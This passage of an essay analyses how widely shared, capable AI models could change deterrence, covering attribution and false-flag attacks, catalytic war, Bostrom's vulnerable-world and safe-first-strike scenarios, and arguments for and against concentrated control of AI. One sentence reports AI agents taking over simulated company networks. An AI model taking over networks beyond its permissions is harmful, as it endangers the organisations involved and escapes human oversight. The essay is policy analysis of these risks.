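Having many actors makes each one safer only if their defensive systems differ. If everyone adopted the same AI defender, 20 actors would be no harder to disarm than one. An attacker would also need to know whether the defenders' systems differed, and uncertainty about this might make it hesitate.

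Bystanders who could retaliate might not want to. Suppose each would gain 2 if anybody punished the attacker, for example because others would then be less likely to attack, but whoever punishes the attacker loses 1. Each would prefer that somebody else do it, a problem game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. If all bystanders reason alike and there are two of them, each will punish the attacker half the time, so at least one will do so 75 per cent of the time. If there are eighteen, each will do so only 4 per cent of the time, and the chance that anyone does falls to 52 per cent.

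Governments try to deter attacks on their allies by promising in advance to respond. NATO announced in 2014 that a cyberattack on one member could trigger its mutual defence commitment, though members would decide case by case. Alliances like this reduce 20 separate actors to a few blocs. That makes punishment more credible, but a quarrel between two small states can then draw in large ones.

### False trails and provoked wars

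If there were only two actors, the victim of an attack would know whom to blame. With more suspects, it has to rely on clues such as the style of the code, the servers and the choice of targets. Suppose the clues fit the real attacker 90 per cent of the time, and all suspects were equally likely to be guilty before the clues were considered. The table shows how sure the victim can be that a suspect who fits the clues is guilty.

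| Number of suspects | Clues fit an innocent suspect 5% of the time | Clues fit an innocent suspect 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 90% | 69% |
| 19 | 50% | 20% |

If everyone uses the same model, the evidence an attack leaves will probably fit innocent suspects more often, because everyone's agents write similar code and try similar methods. Equal capability therefore weakens attribution and the threat of retaliation that depends on it. Political context helps narrow the suspects, since a country at odds with only one neighbour will suspect that neighbour first. But an attacker who knows this could frame that neighbour.

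Attackers already plant false clues. In February 2018 malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and the attackers had copied traces of earlier North Korean code into it. Security researchers exposed the trick within weeks, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. South Korea did not retaliate against the North, but nobody there thought the attack was the beginning of a war.

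In the 1960s Herman Kahn and other nuclear strategists worried about "catalytic" war, in which a third country would provoke two others into fighting. Few countries then had a missile or submarine they could use to do this, but any actor with a capable AI model could stage a cyberattack. With 20 actors, 18 could try to provoke a war between any two. If each independently had a 1 per cent chance of trying during a crisis, at least one would try in about 17 per cent of crises.

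Whether a provocation works depends largely on how survivable the victim's and the suspect's forces are. Suppose the victim of a cyberattack is 50 per cent sure that its rival was responsible, and thinks that if so there is a 60 per cent chance that a full first strike will follow. The victim then faces a 30 per cent chance of being struck. With the payoffs used above for two nuclear rivals, that is enough to justify striking first if only 20 per cent of the rival's force would survive, because the threshold is then 20 per cent. If 80 per cent would survive, the threshold rises to 64 per cent, and striking first is not justified. A state whose own forces are safe can also spend weeks checking the evidence, as the investigators of the Olympic attack did.

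### People nobody can deter

Some people would destroy as much as they could even if it killed them. Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group. In a population of 8.3 billion, that is more than 8,300 people. If 8,300 people each made one attempt and the world's defences stopped 99.9 per cent of them, about eight would succeed.

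The harm from eight successful attacks would depend on the weapon. Eight attacks on hospitals' computers would be terrible for the patients, but the world has survived worse. Eight engineered pandemics might not be survivable. Bostrom describes one kind of "vulnerable" world as having a technology so destructive and easy to use that a few people willing to use it could devastate civilisation. His example is "easy nukes", an imaginary past in which anybody could have made an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

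Deterring some of these people would reduce the risk less than proportionally. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, and the number who would have to act to devastate civilisation is unknown but lies between 1 and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the group would make a difference only if that number is above 5,000, which has a probability of about 7.5 per cent. Halving the risk would require stopping 99 per cent of the group. Bostrom himself estimates that halving the group would cut the risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

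Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which relies on states deterring one another, but even they warn that the spread of AI systems with the skills of hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Unlike those rogue actors, most criminals want money and would rather not go to prison. Police can therefore deter them, but a second strike is not a suitable way to do so.

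### Bostrom's "safe first strike"

Bostrom also describes a danger, which he calls a "safe first strike", that doesn't need any unusual people. He imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track, warheads were so fragile that a distant explosion could destroy them, and nobody could detect a missile launch in time to respond. Neither superpower would have had a second strike. The side that attacked first would have survived almost unharmed, or at least believed it would, so ordinary fear would have been enough to start a war.

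A safe first strike is dangerous even when few governments are capable of it, because it would tempt nearly any of them. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might one day create one. "Easy nukes" would tempt almost nobody, so the danger depends on how many people can build them. Bostrom notes that if only one government in a million would launch a nuclear attack, it hardly matters that a handful could, but with enough people able to build a nuclear weapon, somebody would.

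For now, AI seems a long way from making a first strike safe, although AI agents have taken over simulated company networks. With 20 capable states, an attacker would have to be safe from retaliation by the other 19. As the number of separately protected states rises, a safe first strike becomes harder, but the chance that someone attacks goes up.

Bostrom doubts that caution or better morals would be enough, though he thinks "safe first strike" would be much less frightening if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. His general remedy is stronger global governance. A world authority could order every state to dismantle the dangerous weapons and send inspectors to check, or it could keep its own arsenal in case somebody cheated. He thinks states might need extreme surveillance to guard against the apocalyptic residual, and he describes a system in which everyone wears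 a device with cameras and microphones. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person each year, less than 1 per cent of the world's income.

He adds that domestic surveillance would do little against a safe first strike and might make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have relied on governments with strong control over their people. He also doubts that governments could wait for a clear danger before building such institutions. The superpowers never got rid of their nuclear weapons despite decades of effort, even though both accepted that the risk was real.

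### The trouble with a single authority

Bostrom acknowledges that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology captured it, there might be no rival left to show a better way. He does not weigh this risk against the dangers he describes, and leaves open whether the world is vulnerable at all. The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving the world towards "easy nukes" and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Zuckerberg's objection to concentrated power applies most strongly to a world government, because nobody could retaliate against it.

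Those who would accept concentrated control of AI argue that decentralisation fails if attacking takes few resources and defending takes many. A defender has to guard against every kind of weapon, whereas an attacker needs only one that works. They also argue that deterrence breaks down as the number of attackers grows, so a few governments, probably those of the US and China, should control the most dangerous AI and let everyone else use versions with the dangerous abilities removed.

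The argument is sound if even one cheap and unstoppable weapon exists. It is much weaker for computer security, where defence is sometimes easier than attack. Encrypting a message takes very little computation, and breaking good encryption can be practically impossible, although AI's recent discoveries in cryptography make this less certain.

Some defenders of a monopoly add that most people would still live well under it. Technology would make it easy to be generous, and the more generous rulers could use their own weapons to deter the others from taking everything. But the rulers would face the second-strike problem among themselves. If one ruler could disable the others' weapons in a single strike, the generosity would end once a ruler did so.

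Shared control is a possible compromise. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could, and that he would prefer some form of joint oversight by democracies. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes the remark and objects that no one voted on whether to build the technology. Such oversight would also leave out China, whose labs publish some of the strongest open-weight models.

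Bostrom and Zuckerberg would both control the physical ingredients of a biological attack, though they disagree about much else. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine to make it. The only comparable ingredient for software is computing power. Governments can watch the largest data centres and limit how many copies of a model one group can run at a time, but a single cabinet of chips can run one copy.
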